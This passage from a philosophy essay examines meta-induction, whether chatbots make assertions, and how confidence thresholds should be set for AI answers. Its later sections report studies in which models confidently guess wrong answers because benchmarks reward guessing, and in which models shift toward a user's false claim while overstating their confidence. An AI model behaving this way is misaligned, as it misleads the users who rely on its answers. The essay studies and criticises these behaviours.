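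The standard reply is that we don't have to give all worlds equal weight. Equal weighting is the prior under which the castaway learned nothing from seventeen green birds, so we should expect that learning from the past doesn't help. If we give more weight to worlds with regular patterns, the first method in the table does better on average than the second.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies that the theorems depend on a uniform prior. Loosely speaking, one method beats another on as many priors as it loses on. Schurz answers that counting all priors equally assumes uniformity again, this time over the priors themselves. Schurz seems right that Wolpert's argument gives nobody a reason to distrust induction. But even if we may favour regular worlds, we still don't know which regularities to favour, since the jeweller who believes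 in grue also expects a regular world.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, suggest a weaker standard. Many learning algorithms take both data and a model, which contains assumptions about the problem. We can ask whether such an algorithm does as well as possible given whichever model somebody chooses. The updating rule for the coin, for instance, assumes that the bias stays the same from toss to toss. If a conjuror keeps swapping the coin, the fault is in the model rather than the algorithm.

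### Following the best record

Schurz proposes applying induction to methods of prediction, which he calls meta-induction. We record how well each available method has done, then predict a weighted average of their predictions, giving more weight to methods with better records. His preferred version gives each method a weight of *e* to the power η*S*, where *S* is its total score so far (at most one point per prediction) and η = √(8 ln *m*/(*n* + 1)) for *m* methods and *n* past rounds.

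For example, suppose two forecasters have scored 8 and 5 points over ten days. Then η is about 0.71, and the first forecaster gets 89% of the weight. If the first now gives a 0.9 chance of rain and the second gives 0.2, the meta-inductivist predicts 0.83. If both keep scoring at the same rates, the first will have about 99.9% of the weight by day 100.

Schurz uses results from machine learning to show that, after *n* predictions with *m* methods available, this method's average score can be at most 1.77 × √(ln *m*/*n*) below that of the best available method. With ten methods, the limit is 0.27 after 100 predictions, 0.085 after 1,000 and 0.027 after 10,000. This holds for every sequence of events, even if some of the methods are designed to mislead the meta-inductivist. Copying whichever method has done best so far isn't safe, because a deceptive method could start failing whenever somebody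 copied it. The guarantee requires a suitable measure of error, such as the distance between prediction and outcome, and forecasters must be able to predict averages. Those who can only answer yes or no need a more complicated version.

Wolpert explains that Schurz's result is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because they compare methods in isolation, whereas his result concerns how one method's errors are related to the errors of the methods it draws on. Schurz adds that in the long run, a uniform prior gives probability zero to all the worlds in which meta-induction beats inferior methods, so its better performance there doesn't affect the average.

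He also thinks the result answers David Hume's problem about induction, which is that we can't argue that induction will work because it has worked so far without already relying on induction. The mathematics justifies meta-induction without assuming anything about the future. Scientific induction has a better record than prophecy or astrology, so by meta-induction we should keep using it. But this is only a reason to use it for now, because by the same method we should listen to clairvoyants if they began to do better.

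### The best norm, or a safe way to choose?

Schurz warns that meta-induction isn't the best possible strategy on its own, because it needs competent methods to draw on. Someone who uses it with only ten astrologers to consult will do about as well as the best of them. Even as a way of choosing between methods, it isn't uniquely best, since several versions do equally well in the long run but differ in the short run. So meta-induction is a safe way to choose from the methods we have, and Field can accept that while still doubting that any norm is best.

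Grue is a problem here as well. Suppose a method predicts green until New Year's Eve and blue afterwards. On that day, its record is as good as that of ordinary induction, so it gets the same weight. If these are the only two methods, the meta-inductivist's credence that tomorrow's emerald will be green is 0.5. Schurz replies that nobody has used such methods. He also shows that in the long run we can do nearly as well as any method that switches between the ones we track, as long as it doesn't switch too often. This limits our eventual losses, but it doesn't show that tomorrow's emerald will be green.

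Wolpert thinks the guarantees are weak for real science, because scientists consider only a few theories at a time and don't change their minds after every result. The guarantees still give people with different standards a good reason to keep track of each other's methods. If two people with ten methods each pool them, the limit after 1,000 predictions rises only from 0.085 to 0.097, and neither person can fall far behind the other's best method. If they also use the same weighting rule and the same records, they will make the same predictions from then on, whatever they first thought of each other's methods.

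This requires them to agree on what happened and how to score it. The aunt can find out about the car by looking outside each morning, but a jury may never find out whether Jones did it. When people never learn the result, they can still revise their general standards and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justifying Epistemic Norms*, two groups that start with fairly different standards may well end up justifying very different ones.

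## Do AI systems make assertions?

June read the time from a stopped station clock and made an assertion by passing it on to a friend. The clock showed the wrong time and somebody should have repaired it, but it made no assertion, and nobody would accuse it of breaking the knowledge norm.

Chatbots are harder to classify. They run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train these models further to give helpful answers. Suppose a chatbot with no access to your calendar produces the sentence "The meeting is at 3 PM". *The Polite Liar* (2025) treats this as an assertion that claims knowledge, and criticises models for making assertions without access to any justification. If the chatbot is like June, this criticism is reasonable. If it is like the clock, it has broken no norm of assertion, and we would need some other reason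 to judge its output by one.

### What a chatbot does that a clock doesn't

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, part of a chatbot's function is to be informative, and people keep using chatbots because they often are. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words. People worry about an invented date in the answer to a history question but not in a short story they asked for, which suggests that they take only the answer to present a fact. Third, when somebody challenges an answer, a chatbot will often defend it, explain it, or withdraw it. MacFarlane thought that anyone who asserts something is committed to withdrawing it if it proves untrue, and chatbots at least behave as if they had this commitment.

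Behaviour may not be enough for assertion, though. If ants happened to trace "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, they wouldn't be asserting it. Nor would a person who said it to test a microphone, despite understanding the sentence. Many philosophers think that asserting also requires beliefs and intentions, and perhaps an idea of what the listener is thinking, and they doubt that chatbots have these.

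### Something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for making assertions. First, the speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, which is roughly the function of saying how things are. Second, the people the speaker deals with must be able to sanction the speaker. Models trained only to predict text fail the first requirement. Models fine-tuned for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, keeping to what their sources support), may meet it, but they fail the second.

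As Williams and Bayne explain the account, sanctions work only if people keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to their opinion. But Butlin and Viebahn think a poor rating isn't bad *for* the chatbot, because it has no interests. They compare it to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses of a button for reporting wrong readings. People keep track of the thermometer's credibility and it responds, but it doesn't seem to assert anything about the temperature.

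The thermometer may fail to assert anything for other reasons. Williams and Bayne point out that it can't explain its readings or switch between reporting and storytelling, and that if we imagine it with these abilities, it is less obvious that it asserts nothing. Human speakers don't always have credibility to lose, either. A dying woman who tells a stranger where she hid her money is surely asserting something. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that she is still the sort of being that people can sanction, even if it is too late to do so. That seems right, but it means a remark can be an assertion when the speaker has nothing at stake.

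### Closing the tab

If you walk away while a friend is in the middle of a sentence, you owe them an explanation or an apology. If you close the browser tab while a chatbot is answering, you owe it nothing. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, uses this difference to argue that present language models can't make assertions. The argument goes roughly like this:

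1. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for the listener, which means being disposed to take the listener's goal in the conversation properly into account and to act accordingly.
2. People who receive this respect in a cooperative conversation ought to return it, since otherwise they are free riding.
3. We don't owe chatbots this respect, so they don't have it for us.
4. Chatbots are therefore not cooperative speakers.
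5. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do when a conversation goes well, and this requires the ability to be cooperative.
6. So chatbots can't make assertions.

Some people do feel that they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to gamers who dislike hurting a virtual dog, though they know it isn't real. Small children are a more serious problem for the argument, because they seem to make assertions before they can cooperate in this sense. Almotahari replies that children make assertions only in the everyday sense, and that the argument concerns a narrower, technical sense. But then someone could accept the argument and still think that chatbots make assertions in the everyday sense, as small children do.

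I also doubt the third step. Almotahari suggests that we owe chatbots no respect because rudeness can't harm them. But perhaps a system could reliably take account of what we want to know even if rudeness couldn't harm it. Almotahari would say that this disposition isn't respect, since respect of this kind creates a duty to return it. But then it isn't clear why assertion should require respect rather than just a reliable disposition to get things right for the listener.

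### Whose words are they?

Perhaps someone other than the chatbot makes the assertion. Williams and Bayne recount an example from Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The request she makes is her father's. A chatbot might likewise be a proxy for the company behind it.

This can work when someone endorses what the system writes. If you ask a chatbot to draft an email and then send it under your name, the assertions in it are yours. A police department that lets an AI system issue traffic fines might likewise endorse in advance whatever the system writes. But this doesn't work for "The meeting is at 3 PM", because nobody at the company has seen or endorsed that sentence.

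Butlin and Viebahn raise another problem, which Williams and Bayne accept. Someone who reads out another person's script only relays it, and a chatbot seems to do more than that. A spokesperson who chooses their own words also does more, but they make assertions themselves, about what their employer thinks. A chatbot in this role would therefore need all the abilities that the proxy theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

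Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, worries that nobody may be answerable for what a chatbot says. If I wrongly tell you that the bank is open on Sunday, I owe an apology to you in particular, not to the public. Löhr imagines a future version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that learns its owner's habits. If you order chocolate and receive socks, Amazon has to fix the mistake. But if Alexa wrongly tells you that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks you can't hold Amazon to account, because it sold you a system that has to make mistakes to learn, and its engineers didn't control or foresee this one. We must then either extend our notion of responsibility to cover chatbots, which Löhr prefers, or conclude that they don't really speak and that we have no words for what they do.

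The gap may be narrower than this. A dairy can't predict which bottles of milk will be sour, but it is still responsible for them. Löhr can rightly reply that answering for a faulty product isn't the same as answering for a false statement, but we may not need anyone to answer for a model's false statement as their own assertion. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton holds developers responsible for how they train a model, the organisations that deploy it for where they use it, and users for how far they rely on it. They can all be responsible in these ways without any of them having asserted that the sun was shining.

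### Pretending that it speaks

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that a model's words have no literal meaning, because meaning requires certain intentions that models can't plausibly have. If so, it is puzzling that people learn things from chatbots.

Mallory (2023) tries to explain this in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. Mallory accepts that the outputs are literally meaningless, but holds that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character and its words mean something. People can learn real facts from such games. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you find out where it is by imagining Italy as a boot. So users needn't be deluded when they talk to a chatbot, even if there is no real speaker on the other side.

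Williams and Bayne object that this makes a chatbot a more convincing prop, but no closer to being a speaker than a calculator is. Leighton disputes the claim that there is no meaning to begin with. Maps and written notes have no intentions either, but they have content because people use, check and correct them. If someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" and leaves the note behind, a passer-by can still read it and take an umbrella.

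### "Zoo!"

If a toddler answers "Zoo!" when asked what she did today, it is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call this *proto-assertion*, meaning that she has only some of the abilities that assertion involves, or has them only in part. They think chatbots are proto-asserters too. A model might partly understand "red", much as a blind person can. Models may also have something like beliefs. Williams and Bayne cite experiments by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true, and vice versa.

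Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that being a speech act comes in degrees. Even if it does, we would still need to work out how far the norms apply. When a toddler calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur, we correct her without blaming her and expect her to get better at it. We would hardly be as lenient with a chatbot that advises people about their medicines.

Leighton suggests asking in what sense, and for which purposes, models take part in language, instead of whether they *really* speak. Followers of the philosopher Paul Grice think that speakers must intend listeners to recognise their intentions, and on this view models don't speak. If taking part requires only that people can use, challenge and correct what a model produces, models do take part. Leighton calls models norm-sensitive but not norm-responsible. If you tell a chatbot that you meant Paris, Texas, it apologises and changes its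 answer, but it doesn't treat the first answer as a commitment of its own. If you correct it about the capital of Australia, it may make the same mistake in a new conversation.

The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people who assert something convey, among other things, that they will keep updating on evidence and resolving contradictions if you want to pursue the matter. But a person with severe amnesia still makes assertions today, even though they may repeat a mistake tomorrow, so forgetting can't be the whole difference between people and LLMs.

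On Leighton's proposal, whether AI systems make assertions depends on what we mean by "speaking". Once we have settled that, every judge should reach the same answer, so the proposal isn't a form of norm-relativism. The friend and the lawyer, by contrast, agree that the breakfast remark was an assertion but hold it to different rules.

### Robin and the side gate

We can also test whether models understand what assertion requires of speakers. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assertion and Belief* using Moorean sentences, which sound absurd because people who assert something represent themselves as believing it. They tested 12 models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Eleven were open-weight models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

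For each of 200 propositions, the models judged whether three remarks by someone called Robin made sense. One was Moore's sentence, for example "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". The others ended "but that's okay" and "but it isn't". Overall, the models, like people, accepted the "okay" version most often, then Moore's sentence, then the contradiction. Rewording Moore's sentence generally didn't make the models accept it more often.

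The researchers then changed the scenario so that a teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment, which means the first half of her remark is no longer an assertion. The table shows how much this changed the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points.

| Robin's remark | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The worksheet line, "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
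| The worksheet line, "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" (not on the worksheet) | −4 | +10 |

So the models mostly distinguished between asserting a sentence and reading it out. To test whether they did this by reasoning about the speaker, the researchers described twelve situations that varied the facts and Robin's evidence, beliefs and actions. They asked the models how likely Robin was to make each of four remarks in each situation. Separately, they gave them a remark and asked how likely each situation was.

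In one situation, Robin has checked something and it looked fine, but a feeling makes her believe otherwise. For example, someone might see the evidence that a glass skywalk is safe and still be unable to believe it. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models, and Claude Haiku, predicted that Robin would say that it isn't safe, rather than "It's safe, but I don't believe it is". This fits a belief norm ("assert only what you believe") better than a justification norm, which would let her assert what her evidence supports, as Stella did. But when these models were given the "I don't believe it" remark, their answers indicated that Robin might well be in this situation.

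Such mismatches were common. Of the situations in which the models didn't expect the remark, they treated 27% to 58% as possible explanations of it when they reasoned first, depending on the model family, and 2% to 34% when they didn't. When the models saw Moore's sentence without any context, they rejected it by citing a rule in 70% of their written reasoning, often naming Moore's paradox. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

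The evidence for this is suggestive, but there are other explanations. The models rated what Robin was likely to say rather than what she was entitled to say, and someone frightened of a skywalk probably will call it unsafe. A remark Robin would hardly ever make might still point to the skywalk if she made it. The researchers treated very low ratings as ruling a remark out, so some of the mismatches may depend on the cutoff they chose. They didn't give people the same test, and people aren't always consistent either, as their different answers about Bob and Maria showed.

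The study also concerns Robin's assertions, so it can't settle whether the models make any themselves. But it weakens one argument that they do, which is that chatbots withdraw false answers. A chatbot that does this may have learned that an apology usually comes next, without working out what a speaker owes a listener.

### Judging what nobody asserted

If an airport's departures board shows the wrong gate, passengers can complain and the airport should correct it. Nobody has to decide first whether the board makes assertions. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which people track what each of them is committed to. People can assess a model's outputs as part of this practice, although the model keeps no score. If a model outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM", the sentence can therefore be false or badly supported even if nobody has asserted it.

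Whether the chatbot has made an assertion still affects where the standard comes from. If it has, and a single norm governs all assertions, that norm applies to the chatbot just as it does to June. If it hasn't, people have to choose a standard for its answers and justify it, for example by the harm a wrong answer might do. Borrowing the knowledge norm wouldn't work if chatbots know nothing, because it would rule out even the answer that Paris is the capital of France.

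## How should the standard for AI assertions be set?

Developers hold chatbots to a standard whenever they grade their answers, whether or not those answers count as assertions. They compare chatbots on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores no better than a made-up answer.

### Why guessing pays

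Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of someone it has no information about. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this kind of scoring is one reason models keep hallucinating, or confidently producing plausible falsehoods. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only a little. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that makes a model decline more questions can look worse even if it prevents many errors.

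According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training on human ratings also rewards confidence, because raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in the question itself and instructing the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the belief threshold again, except that the examiner picks it and derives the penalty for a wrong answer from it.

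| Confidence target | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering when 60% confident | Expected score when 85% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −0.5 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the second deduction as 2.) A target of 0 gives the usual grading, in which a wrong guess loses no marks. Several Indian entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did.

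### Two models trade places

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With no mention of deductions, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 49% right and about 44% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% right and about 30% wrong. Here are their average scores per question when the same answers are graded by different targets. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

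| Confidence target | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | −0.83 | −0.53 |
| 0.9 | −3.47 | −2.33 |

GPT-5 does better than the other model in the first row and worse in the others, although the answers and the facts about the world are the same throughout. The two models are like methods A and C in the earlier hundred-question example.

It seems unfair to deduct points under a rule that nobody announced. When the questions included a target of 0.5, both models declined more often, and GPT-5 again scored higher, by 0.18 to 0.14. So some of the difference between them came from how readily they guessed when nobody had told them whether to. This is clearer with an older pair of models, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined most questions and got 16.0%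 right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini was better by plain accuracy, but when both were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher, by 21.8% to 20.2%.

Kalai and colleagues give another reason for stating the target. The ideal deduction for an error would match the harm it does, which varies greatly. An invented meaning for an acronym matters less than a mistake about how many people a lift can carry. Even though examiners will never agree on one deduction for all errors, they can agree on whether a model did well under the one they announced. If the target is always stated, a single model could also be the best at every target.

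They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers conflict. This lowered the plain accuracy scores of all four models in the study. When the questions stated a target, it raised all four models' scores at every target, so developers would have a reason to use it.

But stating a standard doesn't ensure that a model will meet it. At targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models scored below zero without the extra check, so they would have done better by refusing every question. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people seldom state a threshold when they talk to a chatbot. A model could learn to be careful only in exams that announce their deductions for wrong answers.

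### How the latest models score

Artificial Analysis, an independent company that compares AI models, runs a test that does deduct for errors. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a target of 0.5. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and the highest score was 13.

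Models have improved a lot since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which dropped questions that had become too easy, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. The same answers would score 43 at a target of 0.75 and −29 at 0.9, though the model might decline more questions if it were told about the larger deduction.

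The choice of target still affects which model ranks first. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 43, but Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%, while the figures above imply a rate of over 50% for Claude Fable 5.2. But a model could get a rate of 0% by refusing every question, and some very small models do extremely well on this measure. The measure therefore reflects James's advice to shun error but not his advice to believe truth.

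Other tests treat errors more severely. In the company's version of a legal benchmark, a document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. That may suit a law firm, which could lose a case over one invented precedent.

### When the user disagrees

A model that meets a confidence target may still change its judgment when somebody contradicts it. Lee and Chowdhary (2025) tested this in *AssertBench* with 2,000 statements that a fact-checking dataset lists as supported by evidence. They gave each statement to seven models in three versions, in which the user claimed to know it was correct, claimed to know it was incorrect, or didn't know. The models had to agree or disagree and say how confident they were.

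Most models moved towards the user's opinion. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose by over 35% when the user was right and fell by nearly 30% when the user was wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception, since it became more accurate in both cases.

People who say that they know something are often right, so a listener who was only slightly confident should sometimes defer to them. This may partly explain o3-mini's behavior, because its average confidence had been about 89% for the facts it kept to and 71% for those it didn't. But a listener who defers out of uncertainty should still report being uncertain. The gap between o3-mini's stated confidence and its accuracy was about 68 percentage points larger when the user was wrong than when the user was right, compared with about 15 points larger for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

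These models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. The test still detects something that counts as a fault on every view in the debate, since even a norm-relativist thinks the facts are the same whoever is asking.

### Falsehoods or lies

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), an early proposal for a public standard, recommends judging AI systems by the falsehoods they produce and not by whether they intend to deceive. Lying requires such an intention, and it is hard to establish what a model intends, or whether it intends anything. Comparing its output with the facts is usually easier.

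In "Truthful AI", Owain Evans and his colleagues proposed a standard that prohibits "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A well-supported answer that turns out to be false isn't negligent, so despite the paper's title, this standard is closer to the justification norm than to the truth norm. They hoped that the standard would rise as the technology improved, and that institutions would test systems before and after release. They also warned that political interests might capture those institutions and use them for censorship.

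Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google take a similar approach to intentions in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They set aside whether AI systems have justified beliefs and look at how those systems affect what people know. They think trustworthy systems must show that they are competent, be open to checking and correction, and behave as a good inquirer would. They also want systems to fit both individual and collective epistemic norms. But these norms can conflict, since the aunt would like a chatbot that counts her dreams as evidence and her neighbours would not.

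In the meantime, companies have written their own standards. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Its post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026. One of the five values in the new version is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

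That leaves open how sure a model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom did this work at OpenAI, complain that the December 2025 version of the company's Model Spec gave only a vague ranking, with right answers first, not answering second and wrong answers last. Every confidence target between 0 and 1 fits that ranking. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He thinks many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with hard cases.

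Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic says that Claude should basically never lie, even to be kind, and should express no more or less confidence than it has. These rules apply only to sincere assertions, so they don't forbid a persuasive essay or a role-play that a user has asked for.

A company's rule against lying is roughly a belief norm. A model that is sincerely wrong would comply with it, as the cat owner did. The cat owner would also be excused under Evans and colleagues' standard, but a model that is sincere and careless can be at fault. Their standard is also easier for outsiders to check, because they don't have to find out what the model believes.

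### What the law requires

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell asked whether European law already contains such a standard. They found duties of limited scope and proposed a broader one for companies that provide chatbots. They were particularly worried about "careless speech", meaning confident answers with subtle mistakes, oversimplifications or missing sources. One such answer does too little damage for anybody to sue, but millions could gradually make shared knowledge worse.

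Some narrower rules already exist. The European Union's data protection law requires personal data to be accurate. The campaign group noyb relied on this requirement in 2025, after ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as having murdered two of his children. The law protects people chatbots describe, but it doesn't help a user who gets a wrong answer about medicine.

An American executive order of July 2025 covers more subjects but applies only to what the federal government buys. It directs agencies to choose language models that answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second requirement is sensible, but it again leaves open how much uncertainty rules out an unqualified answer.

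### What users expect

Kneer's earlier experiments suggested that people tolerate false remarks that rest on good evidence. Kneer and other researchers have since asked whether people extend this tolerance to machines. The University of Graz's *Kommunikation zwischen Mensch und Maschine* reports a preliminary study with more than 3,000 participants. They considered a traveller asking for the gate of a flight to Paris. Participants still counted the communication as successful when a person at the counter gave a false answer for a good reason, but not when a chatbot did.

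So people may hold humans to a justification norm and chatbots to a truth norm. Or they may simply think of a chatbot as an instrument, like June's station clock, which is no use when it is wrong. The question about success also leaves some doubt, since communication can fail even when nobody has broken a rule.

The study is part of NIHAI, a European project on norms in conversations between people and AI. ERA-LEARN's *Norms in language-based Human-AI Interaction* gives its dates as March 2025 to February 2028. According to HERA's *NIHAI*, the researchers will compare expectations across languages and cultures and test guidelines with companies that build AI applications.

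However, people don't always want the truth from machines. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) describes a study in which participants defended a robot's lie because it spared a patient unnecessary pain. Most thought nothing could justify a cleaning robot secretly filming people, and they tended to blame the developers or owners for such deceptions. Anthropic's rule against kind lies therefore forbids lies that some users would accept.

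Even if every user demanded only true answers, developers would still need a rule for how much support an answer must have, because a chatbot can't identify which of its well-supported answers are false.

### One question, four policies

Someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take a hay fever tablet as well. Suppose "Yes, it's safe" has a 92% chance of being right, and the model's confidence is also 92%. The thresholds below are invented.

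| Policy | Rule for a flat "yes" | Result at 92% |
|---|---|---|
| Single knowledge standard | The system must know that it is safe | Unclear, since it depends on whether the system can know this |
| Threshold set by the stakes | A false "yes" is 50 times as bad as a true one is good, so the threshold is about 98% | No flat answer |
| Threshold chosen by the user | The user asks for 90% | "Yes, it's safe" |
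| Standard set by a regulator | 95% for every question about medicines | No flat answer |

Whichever policy applies, the chatbot could still answer, "Probably, but check with a pharmacist." This is often the best thing to tell people. But Kalai and colleagues mention that some people ignore warnings about low confidence. A chatbot that hedged every answer would train more people to ignore them.

**A single knowledge standard.** If every chatbot asserted only what it knew, a flat "yes" would mean the same to everyone. A user could forward it to a relative without explaining what level of confidence they had asked for. But nobody knows how to apply the standard. If people can't know from the odds alone that a lottery ticket has lost, a system that relies on statistical patterns may never know that two medicines are safe together. It would then have to keep quiet about almost everything. A company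 could announce that 99% confidence counts as knowledge, but it would then be using a confidence threshold and calling it knowledge. It would also be deciding how much its own product knows, so the judgement would hardly be neutral.

**A threshold set by the stakes** gives the right result for the cook with two guests, and it would let a chatbot answer a quiz question more freely than a question about medicines. But the chatbot often can't tell what the stakes are, because the user may not have mentioned a kidney disease, just as a guest may not mention an allergy.

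Silence can also do harm. Suppose a true answer earns 1 point, a false one loses *W*, and giving no answer loses *S*. At confidence *c*, answering is better when *c* − (1 − *c*)*W* > −*S*, which simplifies to *c* > (*W* − *S*)/(1 + *W*). With *W* at 50, the threshold is 98% if silence loses nothing. If silence loses 10, perhaps because the user has no pharmacist nearby and will stop taking the blood pressure tablets to be safe, the threshold falls to 78%, and the chatbot should then answer.

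Companies have reasons to get both numbers wrong. A user can sue over false reassurance but can hardly sue over "Ask your doctor", so a company that fears lawsuits will exaggerate *W* and neglect *S*. OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals of an earlier Model Spec. A company that fears losing customers is tempted to do the opposite, because people like confident answers.

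The user could choose the threshold, since they will take the tablet and know better than anyone how miserable the hay fever is. OpenAI gives a related reason for letting people direct its models in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. If the company trained them to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

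But few users could say whether they want 90% or 98%. If they leave the threshold at its default, the company has chosen for them. Those who do change it may lower it until they get the answer they hoped for. And if a parent is asking about a child's medicine, the parent chooses the threshold but the child bears the risk.

**A regulator could set the standard.** A regulator can bind every company at once, so a careful company wouldn't lose customers to a bolder one. It can also demand test results that users can't get. Wachter and colleagues favour settling the details through open, democratic processes, which would give the public a say it doesn't have over a company's own document.

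The main danger, which Evans and colleagues raised, is that whoever penalises false answers must decide which answers are false, and governments have their own preferences about that. The American order that requires truthful models also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of them, and a later government could use the same power to exclude something else. Even a regulator with no political aims will probably hear more complaints about people whom a chatbot harmed than about people it could have helped, so it is likely to set the threshold too high.

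The last two policies can work together. A regulator could require at least 95% for questions about medicines and let users ask for a higher threshold. This would protect the child, but the user who has no pharmacist would still be worse off.

### When experts draw the line in different places

Suppose the user asks whether a clinic reading of 134 over 82 counts as high blood pressure. The main American guideline has used 130 over 80 as the threshold since 2017. The British guideline uses 140 over 90 for clinic readings.

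None of the thresholds helps here, because a model could be certain of the reading and of the results of every trial and still have no reason to prefer one cut-off to the other. A British regulator might mark "yes" as false, and an American one might mark "no" as false. If users could choose the guideline, many would pick one that classifies them as healthy.

The chatbot can avoid this by answering that the reading is high by the American guideline but not by the British one. That is simply true, and a judge in either country can check it. But the user probably wants to know whether to start treatment, which depends partly on how they weigh a lower risk of stroke against side effects and taking a tablet every day. A good doctor would ask about that before answering, and a chatbot could too.
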